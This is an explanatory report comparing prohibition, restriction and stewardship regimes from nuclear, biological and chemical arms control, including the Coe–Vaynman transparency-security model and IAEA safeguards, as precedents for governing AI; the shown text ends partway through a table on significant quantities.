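# Stewardship or prohibition for dangerous technologies: what nuclear and biological arms control suggest for AI

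## What do prohibition, restriction and stewardship mean?

Governments have three broad ways of dealing with a technology that could do great harm. They can forbid it (prohibition), permit it up to a limit (restriction), or let it continue under lasting supervision (stewardship). Since 1945 they have tried all three on nuclear, biological and chemical technology, often at the same time. The record is mixed, and people on almost any side of the debate about artificial intelligence (AI) can find a precedent in it. In late 2026 the proposals for AI range from a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, to letting companies police themselves.

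Uranium enrichment illustrates the choice well because different countries are subject to different rules for the same process. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1% in natural uranium. The power reactor at Bushehr in Iran uses fuel enriched to 4.5%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. The same kind of fast-spinning centrifuge can produce both.

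### One process under three rules

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) accepted a ban on enrichment. Article 7 of its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States bars it from having enrichment facilities or doing anything related to enrichment on its territory. If it changes its mind, the United States may stop cooperating and demand its materials and technology back, according to the Arms Control Association. Critics noted at the time that the condition did not bind other suppliers, such as France. The papers the White House sent to the U.S. House of Representatives (2009) give the agreement a 30-year term and describe the promise to forgo enrichment as the first from any American partner in an agreement of this type. The UAE also accepted the Additional Protocol, an add-on to ordinary inspection agreements that allows short-notice inspections of any facility and remote monitoring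 of declared ones, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-331*.

In the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (*JCPOA*, 2015), Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to cap its uranium enrichment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists the terms: Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep a stockpile below 300 kilograms (down from 10,000), both for 15 years; it could operate no more than 6,104 centrifuges; and key sites would be under continuous international monitoring. Ministers were to meet at least every two years and decide by consensus. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched far beyond the cap.

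The third possibility is permission with supervision. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, doesn't limit how far a member can enrich uranium, as long as the member uses its nuclear material peacefully and allows inspections. Japan and the Netherlands run commercial enrichment plants under these terms. Saudi Arabia may follow, since a proposed agreement with the United States offers it a path to enrichment of up to 20%, possibly with American technology, according to the Arms Control Association's (2026) reading of the text. Saudi Arabia says it wants only reactor fuel, but its officials have openly threatened to acquire a bomb if Iran does. It has also refused the Additional Protocol, so inspectors would lack the rights that the UAE granted them, even though the UAE gave up enrichment altogether.

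### Three definitions and five questions

A *prohibition* is a rule that nobody may develop, hold or use something. It can cover the whole world or, as in the UAE, one territory. A *moratorium* is a prohibition that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. A *restriction* permits something but limits its number, size, location or purpose, or who may hold it. *Stewardship* lets a technology continue under ongoing duties of care, outside supervision, and rules that change as the technology does.

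| | Prohibition | Restriction | Stewardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden? | The thing itself | Anything past the limit | Work that neglects the duties or escapes supervision |
| Who may continue? | Nobody | Those within the limit, sometimes only named holders | Anyone who accepts the duties |
| Who checks? | Inspectors or rival states, looking for any trace | Inspectors or rival states, counting and measuring | A standing supervisor with regular access |
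| How does the rule change? | By a new agreement; a moratorium lapses on its date or condition | By renegotiation or expiry | By routine revision |
| What follows a breach? | Penalties, or loss of whatever the ban was traded for | A return to the limit, or the other side drops its own | Correction first, then loss of permission |

Arms-control specialists usually classify measures differently. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes four kinds: keeping the underlying technology from spreading, banning a weapon while leaving the technology available, limiting how many weapons a state may have, and regulating their use in war. All four fit under prohibition or restriction. The list has no separate category for stewardship, presumably because arms control begins with weapons, and few people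 want to steward a weapon they could eliminate. Stewardship becomes a serious option once the technology has a civilian use that people want to keep.

Negotiators can agree on who checks compliance and what follows a breach, and then find that neither arrangement works, as has happened with Iran. On 12 June 2025 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects civil nuclear material, found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States soon joined in. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to a confidential report described in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant,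 its report says* (2026).

The agency also could not verify Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, which it puts at 440.9 kilograms. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the United States threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press report *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). An interim agreement that President Trump signed in June 2026 calls on Iran to dilute the stockpile (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026), but that promise is hard to trust while inspectors cannot see the material.

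The IAEA's board took until September 2026 to impose the formal penalty of reporting Iran to the UN Security Council. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, judged concrete action there unlikely because Russia and China hold vetoes. The bombing had already wrecked most of the enrichment programme, which no resolution had done, but it also left inspectors unable to see what remained.

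### Mixed regimes

Most regimes that have lasted combine prohibition, restriction and stewardship. The nuclear order bans weapons for most states but recognises five as holders. For decades, treaties between Washington and Moscow capped the two largest arsenals. Civil reactors operate under national regulators and, in most countries, IAEA inspection. One of these controls can also end while another continues. The Bushehr power reactor is the only Iranian facility the IAEA has inspected since June 2025, most recently in September 2026, so its supervision has continued after the cap on Iranian enrichment ended.

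In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), the political scientist Robert Trager thinks that a mixture of this kind is the realistic form for some newer technologies too. His example is lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. He argues that some powerful states will neither give them up nor admit the intrusive inspectors that a full ban would need, just as the Soviet Union rejected strict monitoring when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946. He would therefore let a small number of states hold the technology and offer security guarantees to those that forgo it. The holders would then have a reason to police the rule, since it protects their special status. One objection is that everyone else has to accept permanent inequality and trust the guarantees. Most states accepted such terms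 for nuclear weapons, but a technology also used throughout the civilian economy would be far harder to give up.

### Where the ideas come from

The modern case for giving up whole lines of technology owes much to Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* (2000). Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and above all about things that could copy themselves. He rejected defensive shields and escape into space, and concluded that the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. By his account, the United States saw that such weapons would be very hard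 to create but easy to copy, so building them would arm its enemies.

Relinquishment is looser than prohibition as defined above, because one country can choose it without binding anyone else. Joy also spoke of "limiting", and suggested that cutting the world's nuclear weapons to 100, which is a restriction, would remove the threat of extinction. He wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle on colleagues, which are duties of care. His historical example is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union committed large-scale violations of the treaty that followed the American decision, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

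The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (2000), arguing that these developments were inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. This early argument for stewardship depends heavily on the premise of inevitability. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected evidence against that premise in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). By his count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also dropped radiological "death dust" weapons, and the United States gave up nuclear-powered cruise missiles. Given these cases, Kurzweil's premise looks too strong. But they support prohibition less than they may seem to, because Maas finds that cost, doubts about feasibility and bureaucratic infighting explain many of them, and risk or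 treaty commitments only a few. They leave open whether a rule can make governments drop a technology they badly want.

Stewardship as a term for governing research comes from a different literature. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten defined responsible innovation as taking care of the future through "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present". They asked researchers and funders to anticipate consequences, examine their own assumptions, include the public, and change course in response. Their test case was a British climate-engineering project that planned an outdoor trial, spraying water from a tethered balloon. The funders required the trial to pass a review of its social and technical risks. The researchers cancelled it in 2012 although nobody had forbidden it, which shows that stewardship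 can also lead to work being stopped.

"Stewardship" has no settled meaning in arms control. Its best-known use is in the American "stockpile stewardship" programme, which keeps nuclear warheads reliable without test explosions and has little to do with supervising a civilian technology. This report uses the sense defined above, which is stricter than the 2013 definition because it requires a supervisor from outside. A laboratory that reflects carefully on its own work but answers to nobody is therefore practising self-governance rather than stewardship.

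### Dual-use technology, verification and AI

A *dual-use* technology has both peaceful and harmful uses. *Verification* means gathering and judging evidence that a party keeps an agreement. Joy's *Wired* essay argued that the harder it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, the harder it is to verify that the forbidden work has stopped. Joy thought nuclear technology was fairly easy to verify because its military and commercial sides were reasonably separable and radioactivity is easy to measure. Enrichment complicates his view, since the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But uranium is a physical substance, so inspectors can weigh it and measure how enriched it is if they can get into the plant.

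*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a rule for frontier AI covers different systems from year to year. *Compute* is the computing work, and the chips that do it, used to train and run AI models. It is the part of AI most like uranium, because someone has to make the chips and house them. A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. *Open weights* are weights that a developer has published for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall them from people who have copied them, which rules out a remedy like the one in the UAE agreement, where the United States can demand its nuclear equipment back.

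### Four tests of success

Any of these regimes can be judged by whether the dangerous activity fell, whether anyone found cheating in time, whether the benefits survived, and whether the regime lasted.

The fall in dangerous activity is the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with a world without the rule. CNAS count an agreement as successful when it restrains what states do, and treat success as a matter of degree because few agreements are never violated. They also observe that many successful agreements cover weapons of little military value, so a treaty may get credit for restraint that would have happened anyway. Maas warns that arms control can also get too little credit, because people remember its failures more than the weapons nobody built. Trager concedes that nobody can be very certain what states would have done without the Biological Weapons Convention. He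 still thinks it mattered, because only Syria had recently claimed to possess such weapons and a scientist could not admit to working on them.

"In time" means while the other parties can still do something about the cheating, and how long they have depends on the technology. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but the agency has not done one in Iran since June 2025.

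The UAE gave up enrichment and still runs four power reactors at Barakah, so a ban on one step need not deprive a country of the whole technology. But sharing the benefits may increase the danger. Trager cites critics who contend that help with peaceful nuclear technology, offered in return for forgoing weapons, led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have sought.

The cap on Iranian enrichment was meant to last 15 years, but the United States withdrew after three. How long such limits last depends partly on what neighbouring countries are allowed to do. The UAE's ban on enrichment has held since 2009, but a minute attached to the agreement entitles the UAE to ask for new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country a better deal. The UAE could therefore ask for new terms if a US agreement with Saudi Arabia allowed enrichment.

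## When can rivals agree to limit a weapon and check that the limit is kept?

Two states in an arms race could usually both save money by agreeing to stop. Fear of cheating only partly explains why such agreements are uncommon, because an honest state could let its rival's inspectors look wherever they liked. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states.

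In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspection is a large part of the reason rivals seldom agree to limit weapons. Inspectors with enough access to catch cheating may also learn secrets that would help their government win a war. This problem is called the *transparency-security trade-off*.

### How the model works

In the model, states A and B share something valuable, such as disputed territory, which is worth 1 in every period. A can end the sharing at any time by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms, each of which is costly. Otherwise it offers B a share. B decides whether to admit monitors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to pay for a secret arms programme. If the programme succeeds, everybody knows at once and B can demand more. If it has not yet succeeded, A may or may not find out that B is trying.

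Without a deal, B arms, and A either puts up with it or acts. Under a deal, B holds back and A gives it a larger share for as long as A detects no cheating. B has no reason to cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

where:

- δ is the weight that both states give to the next period compared with the present one;
- λ is the chance that one period of secret effort succeeds;
- τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded;
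- S is the surplus, meaning the value that a deal saves the two states together;
- k is what one period of effort costs B;
- W is what conflict would be worth to B once it had the new weapons;
- V is what B would get if A caught and punished it.

The right-hand side is B's incentive to cheat, the likely gain from arming minus its cost. The left-hand side is B's expected loss from cheating. B loses the surplus if the cheating comes to light, either because the programme succeeds (λ) or because A catches it first (τ(1 − λ)). The condition therefore sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

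A may be able to meet that minimum with its own spies and satellites. If it can't, B has to let inspectors in, and what they learn may improve A's prospects in a war. The deal must then be secure for B as well:

1 + δW_A(τ) − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)N] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W_A(τ) is what conflict would be worth to A after inspecting thoroughly enough to reach τ, and N is what B gets when there is no deal. The right-hand side is the value of all periods together. The left-hand side is the sum of the current period's value of 1, which the two states have already divided before either can break off, what A could gain by attacking with its inspectors' knowledge, and what B could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the left-hand side is larger, no division of the benefits can keep both states in the deal.

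### A worked example

We can illustrate these conditions with invented numbers. With δ = 0.98, all periods together are worth 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. Suppose conflict is worth 22 to each side, so it destroys 50 − 2 × 22 = 6. At these values A would rather fight than let B arm, so the two sides fight if there is no deal, and S = 6. Let k = 0.2 and W = 35.

If a secret programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period (λ = 0.1), B's temptation is −0.2 + 0.98 × 0.1 × (35 − 22) = 1.074. The left-hand side is 0.98 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 6, or 0.588 + 5.292τ, so a deal needs τ of at least about 0.09. At λ = 0.3, the temptation is 3.622 and the left-hand side is 1.764 + 4.116τ, so a deal needs τ of at least about 0.45.

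A can offer B at most 28 of the 50, because A could get 22 by fighting. B would end up with 35 if it cheated successfully, a gain of 7, and with 22 if it were caught, a loss of 6. B therefore keeps to the limit once A is roughly as likely to catch the programme as the programme is to succeed, so A has to watch a faster programme more closely.

Now suppose that inspection makes conflict worth 22 + cτ to A and 22 − cτ to B, where c measures how much military advantage A gains from the inspections.

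| λ | c | Detection A needs | Detection B can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | Any | Deal |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.45 | Any | Deal |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.53 | Any | Deal |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.57 | Up to 0.77 | Deal within a narrow range |
| 0.3 | 8 | More than 1 (impossible) | Up to 0.29 | No deal |

The leak limits how much inspection B can risk. It also raises the minimum inspection A needs, because a stronger A can insist on a larger share and has less left to reward B for restraint.

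Coe and Vaynman conclude that if nothing leaks, a deal is always possible, however tempting cheating may be. Under perfect monitoring, A would see B start to arm and could respond just as it would have without a deal. But this conclusion depends on their assumption that each period is short, so that little arming can succeed before A reacts. In the example, once λ exceeds about 0.48, even certain detection cannot support a deal, because B is too likely to have the weapon before A can react.

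### A hundred warheads or none

The paper claims that a state with nuclear expertise needs less monitoring under a limit of a hundred warheads than under a limit of zero. Ten hidden warheads would greatly strengthen a country that is supposed to have none, but would add little to an arsenal of a hundred. In the model, the higher limit makes W − V smaller. In the example with λ = 0.3 and no leak, if cheating raised the value of conflict to 31 instead of 35, the detection A needs would fall from 0.45 to about 0.17.

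A good reply is that verification is much easier when the mere existence of a weapon breaks the treaty, as Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz wrote in a 2018 column for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. One photograph of a banned missile proves a violation, but if the treaty allows a hundred missiles, an inspector who sees one learns very little unless someone has counted all the others.

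Both claims can be true. A ban makes each sighting more informative, so the same inspectors achieve a higher τ, but it also raises the τ that the parties need, because a small breach matters more. Blair and Schwartz wrote about the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little, and the gain in detection probably outweighed the higher standard required. For a ban on all nuclear weapons, Coe and Vaynman's point looks stronger, because warheads are small and a handful could be decisive against a rival that had none.

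Blair and Schwartz generally did not favour bans, because a ban leaves little room to adjust. About 95% of China's missiles would have violated the INF Treaty if China had belonged to it. As China grew stronger, the United States and Russia both had reason to want at least a few such missiles themselves. Blair and Schwartz thought a limit on these missiles might have survived when the ban was failing.

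A ban can also simplify checking by covering civilian goods. Between the world wars, the great powers struggled to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman point out that these powers could have avoided the problem by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles. They would then have given up all civilian use of motor vehicles, and Coe and Vaynman's model does not include that kind of loss.

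### What happened in practice

How severe the trade-off is depends on what else inspectors would see. To check a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, they visit a few large plants, which are often civilian. To check a ban on turning that material into a weapon, they could have to visit many military bases, where the work is small in scale and resembles ordinary explosives testing. Coe and Vaynman think this is why inspectors under the 2015 nuclear deal monitored Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants closely but had no easy access to the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Visits to those bases could also have helped the United States choose targets.

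By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Proving this might have spared it the 2003 invasion, yet it kept obstructing UN inspectors. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared more for his life than for his weapons secrets. The United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq's Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so inspectors could hardly investigate the programmes without learning about his security. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with that security, including his palaces.

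American officials took Saddam's obstruction of the inspectors as a sign of guilt. There is good evidence that he was trying to protect his regime, since on captured tapes he and his officials discuss whether a new request from the inspectors would endanger it. Coe and Vaynman also argue that there would have been no war without this trade-off between openness and security. That claim is harder to accept, because a government already working to remove Saddam might have continued whatever the inspectors found.

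In the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers limited the size, total tonnage and guns of their large warships, but agreed on no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought small excesses in tonnage might escape notice but large ones would not.

The same governments failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and conscription could quickly enlarge an army, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused them, partly because it had so few weapons in store. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers worried that France would stop believing Britain's promise of protection against Germany if it saw how few weapons there were. The United States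 feared that inspections would teach Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman say inspectors could technically have checked compliance, because the Allies had already carried out inspections in defeated Germany and both Britain and France thought they had worked. Later research suggests the inspections worked less well than the two countries believed. In the appendix to *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe cite a historian's finding that the firm Rheinmetall made artillery under the guise of railway development while Allied inspectors were supervising German industry. The naval limits held until Germany and Japan abandoned them in the mid-1930s, and governments spent less on large warships in the meantime.

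**The missile freeze and SALT I.** In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long- and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. It asked for extensive inspections on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman show from the archives that American officials privately disliked inspections too, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about American warheads. In 1972 the two governments signed a similar agreement, SALT I, without inspections. By then satellites could reliably detect launchers, though not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead of missiles.

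Vaynman later offered a different explanation, in work with Volpe. Vaynman and Volpe note that American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles, which made the two hard to tell apart. By the early 1970s its missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known open pads. By this account, the missiles had become easier to recognise regardless of what satellites could do.

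The two explanations are compatible, since a silo helps a rival only if the rival can see it. But both changes happened within the same few years, so one failed negotiation and one successful one are not enough to determine how much each contributed. The balance of forces had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind in numbers, which was reason enough to refuse it.

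**The 1963 test ban.** Seismographs could not always distinguish underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, so the United States and Britain wanted to inspect suspicious sites. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union regarded compulsory inspection as espionage, although it accepted a few visits in principle. By 1963 it was offering up to three a year, but the United States wanted seven, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty the three countries signed that year bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. This outcome fits the model, because the parties kept the part of the ban that they could check from outside. The small gap between three visits and seven fits less well. If the Soviet Union could accept three visits, four more seem unlikely to have endangered it, so mistrust and domestic politics probably mattered too.

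The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. The United States first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American defence plants. The eventual solution included a type of X-ray sensor at the gate of one Soviet missile plant. The plant made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. The sensor could tell the two missiles apart by measuring the second stage through the closed canister, without revealing much else. In terms of the worked example, American engineers found a way to raise τ while keeping c low.

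Leaders can also change their minds about how much they need to hide, as Egel and Vaynman (2021) note in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*. Some Soviet leaders concluded that the generals who opposed inspections were mostly protecting themselves from embarrassment. In the model, discovered cheating ends the deal, but Egel and Vaynman also describe milder responses. When the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the United States stayed in that treaty and went on to negotiate the INF Treaty while the violation was still unresolved.

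The model also assumes that each side knows how tempted the other is to cheat. Vaynman argues in her book that deals become more likely when political upheaval makes a rival harder to read. A government that is sure its enemy will cheat has no reason to negotiate, but if it begins to doubt this, it may risk a deal and demand strict inspections. In September 1987 President Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Vaynman thinks this uncertainty probably helped produce the INF Treaty three months later.

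### Which technologies are easiest to limit?

Vaynman and Volpe apply the same trade-off to dual-use technologies. Their dataset covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms, from firearms to satellites. They rate each one as high or low on two dimensions.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. *Integration* is how widely a technology is used across armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the range of uses and the cost of adding another unit. When distinguishability is low, a rival needs more intrusive inspection to reach a given τ. High integration raises c because an inspector examining a widely used technology also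 sees many other things.

| | Niche technology | Integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to a deal. Long-range rockets since 1970; early satellites | Inspection is risky but often unnecessary. Warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Inspection is necessary but tolerable. Nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone": inspection is necessary and too risky. Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953 |

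The 24 technologies yield 29 cases because some moved between zones. Sixteen cases are distinguishable and integrated, six are indistinguishable and niche, five are in the dead zone, and only two are in the easiest zone.

The most persuasive part of Vaynman and Volpe's study compares the same technology at different times, which holds the technology roughly constant. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could generally tell what a Soviet satellite was for. The superpowers agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, without provisions for checking compliance. During the 1970s satellites spread through the armed forces and the economy, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 failed. In the first round, Soviet negotiators wanted the American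 Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections needed to try would disclose too much. Worsening relations between the superpowers at the end of the 1970s may also have contributed to the failure, but Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had stalled over verification before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

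They classify nuclear technology as indistinguishable but niche. The whole path to a weapon, not just enrichment, looks peaceful until late on. But nuclear plants usually stand apart from other industry and from conventional forces, so an inspector learns little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their civil nuclear programme, but they did not mention any wider military danger. This separation helps explain why so many states have accepted nuclear inspections.

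Military and civilian uses of *biotechnology* are indistinguishable throughout the period, because the same equipment and microbes serve medicine, defence and attack. Vaynman and Volpe classify the technology as niche until 1953 and place it in the dead zone afterwards, as its civilian uses spread. States nevertheless agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but it included no inspections. They count this case as moderate support for their theory, because other states struggled to detect Soviet violations.

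Whether the biological weapons treaty fits the theory depends on the date chosen for the change. The boundary is the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, but Vaynman and Volpe write in their appendix that genetic engineering was what mattered for civilian use, and that its applications exploded in 1973. If the boundary were 1973, the treaty would fall in the same zone as the nuclear inspections. The theory predicts either intrusive checks or a narrow agreement in that zone, but the treaty was broad and had no checks.

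Chemical technology raises a similar doubt. The appendix grades it the same as modern biotechnology, because both have military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and both are niche in the armed forces but widespread in the economy. Yet chemical technology is placed in the zone where arms control is more likely, and a treaty with intrusive inspections followed in 1993. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the chemical industry was mature and already heavily regulated, so it had fewer secrets to lose than biotechnology companies did. That is plausible, but it relies on a third factor, since the paper's two dimensions don't separate the two technologies.

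The dataset has the usual weaknesses of qualitative work. Each grade is a judgement between two values, made by someone who already knows whether a treaty followed. Several cases are weak evidence either way, since states had other reasons not to limit early firearms or hypersonic missiles. Vaynman and Volpe did exclude technologies that states had little reason to limit, such as semiconductors and electricity, which would have filled the dead zone with easy confirmations. The classification is useful for identifying what kind of obstacle a negotiator will face, but it is weaker evidence that a particular agreement is impossible, because the dead zone contains five cases and one of them produced a treaty.

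Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they have when a technology falls in the dead zone, as they also expect AI to. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by prohibiting the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production. Use is easier to observe than possession, but Vaynman and Volpe concede that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

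## How do nuclear safeguards permit a technology while guarding against its misuse?

Nuclear power is the largest case in which governments have let outsiders inspect a dangerous technology so that everyone could keep using it. *Safeguards* are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They were a second choice. In 1946, the American government's advisers thought inspection alone could never be enough and proposed that an international body own the dangerous parts of the industry.

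### International ownership

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the group behind the proposal. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how it would have worked. A United Nations Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear activity with a military use. States could keep power reactors under licence, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it (this later proved technically impossible). The Authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. It would also do its own research, because the group thought that an agency without technical expertise would not recognise new threats (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

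Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, told the UN's atomic energy commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch had made the plan much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Under his version, violators would face swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The process would start with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until the system was running. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban the bomb first and destroy all existing ones within three months. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

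Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", and the evidence supports this. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what the Americans didn't know about its uranium resources and scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to disclose both before the United States decided whether to continue. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. The veto dispute probably mattered less than Baruch believed, since the other states could always have gone to war over a serious violation without a vote.

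A softer plan might have kept the talks going longer, but it is hard to think of one that both governments would have signed. Owning all the mines would also have become unworkable, because by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be far more abundant than the planners of 1946 believed.

### The bargain that replaced it

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a looser arrangement called Atoms for Peace, under which the United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons, and an international agency would oversee the exchange. That agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957 with much less power than the Authority would have had, because states and companies kept ownership of their nuclear material.

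The agency also has to promote the technology it inspects. Its Statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and the standard inspection agreement requires it to avoid hampering a country's development. Teaching slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) present this as a reason to expect little from inspections. There is a conflict of interest, but many governments would have had little reason to let inspectors in without the promise of help with nuclear technology.

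The NPT turned the exchange into a general bargain in 1968. The states that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to pass them on. The others promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of good-faith negotiations on disarmament, with no deadline. Disarmament remains a source of grievance, and the treaty's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document (Perry World House, 2026).

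Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, thinks the Non-Proliferation Treaty was at first "more signal than barrier". France and China did not join until 1992, and several states with weapons programmes also stayed out for many years. Nearly all countries now belong, but those without nuclear weapons face the fullest checks. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, inspectors check only particular facilities or items. The five recognised weapon states accept safeguards voluntarily at selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

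### How the checks work

Safeguards resemble a financial audit. A state declares its nuclear material and describes each facility that handles it, including the layout and the route the material takes. It is supposed to provide the description as soon as it decides to build a facility, so that inspectors can plan where to measure. Reuters reports that Iran has never shown the IAEA these designs for its enrichment plant at Isfahan.

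The operator then keeps accounts. It takes the stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the stock it measures at the end. Specialists call the difference "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal, because instruments are imperfect and plutonium powder sticks in cracks and pipes. Inspectors take their own measurements to check that the operator has not falsified its figures.

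Between inspections, seals show whether anyone has opened a tank, and cameras record movements of fuel. During inspections, inspectors count items and take samples for analysis. They have to allow for deception, such as the dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another site for the length of an inspection that the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary mentions. Since the mid-1990s, inspectors have also collected particles from surfaces in enrichment plants. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes an assessment that this sampling greatly improved the odds of catching a plant that secretly makes highly enriched uranium, because some particles nearly always escape.

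If inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the agency's board can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran. The agency cannot itself force a state to comply.

### How much could go missing?

The IAEA plans its inspections around the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect that this amount is missing.

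| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
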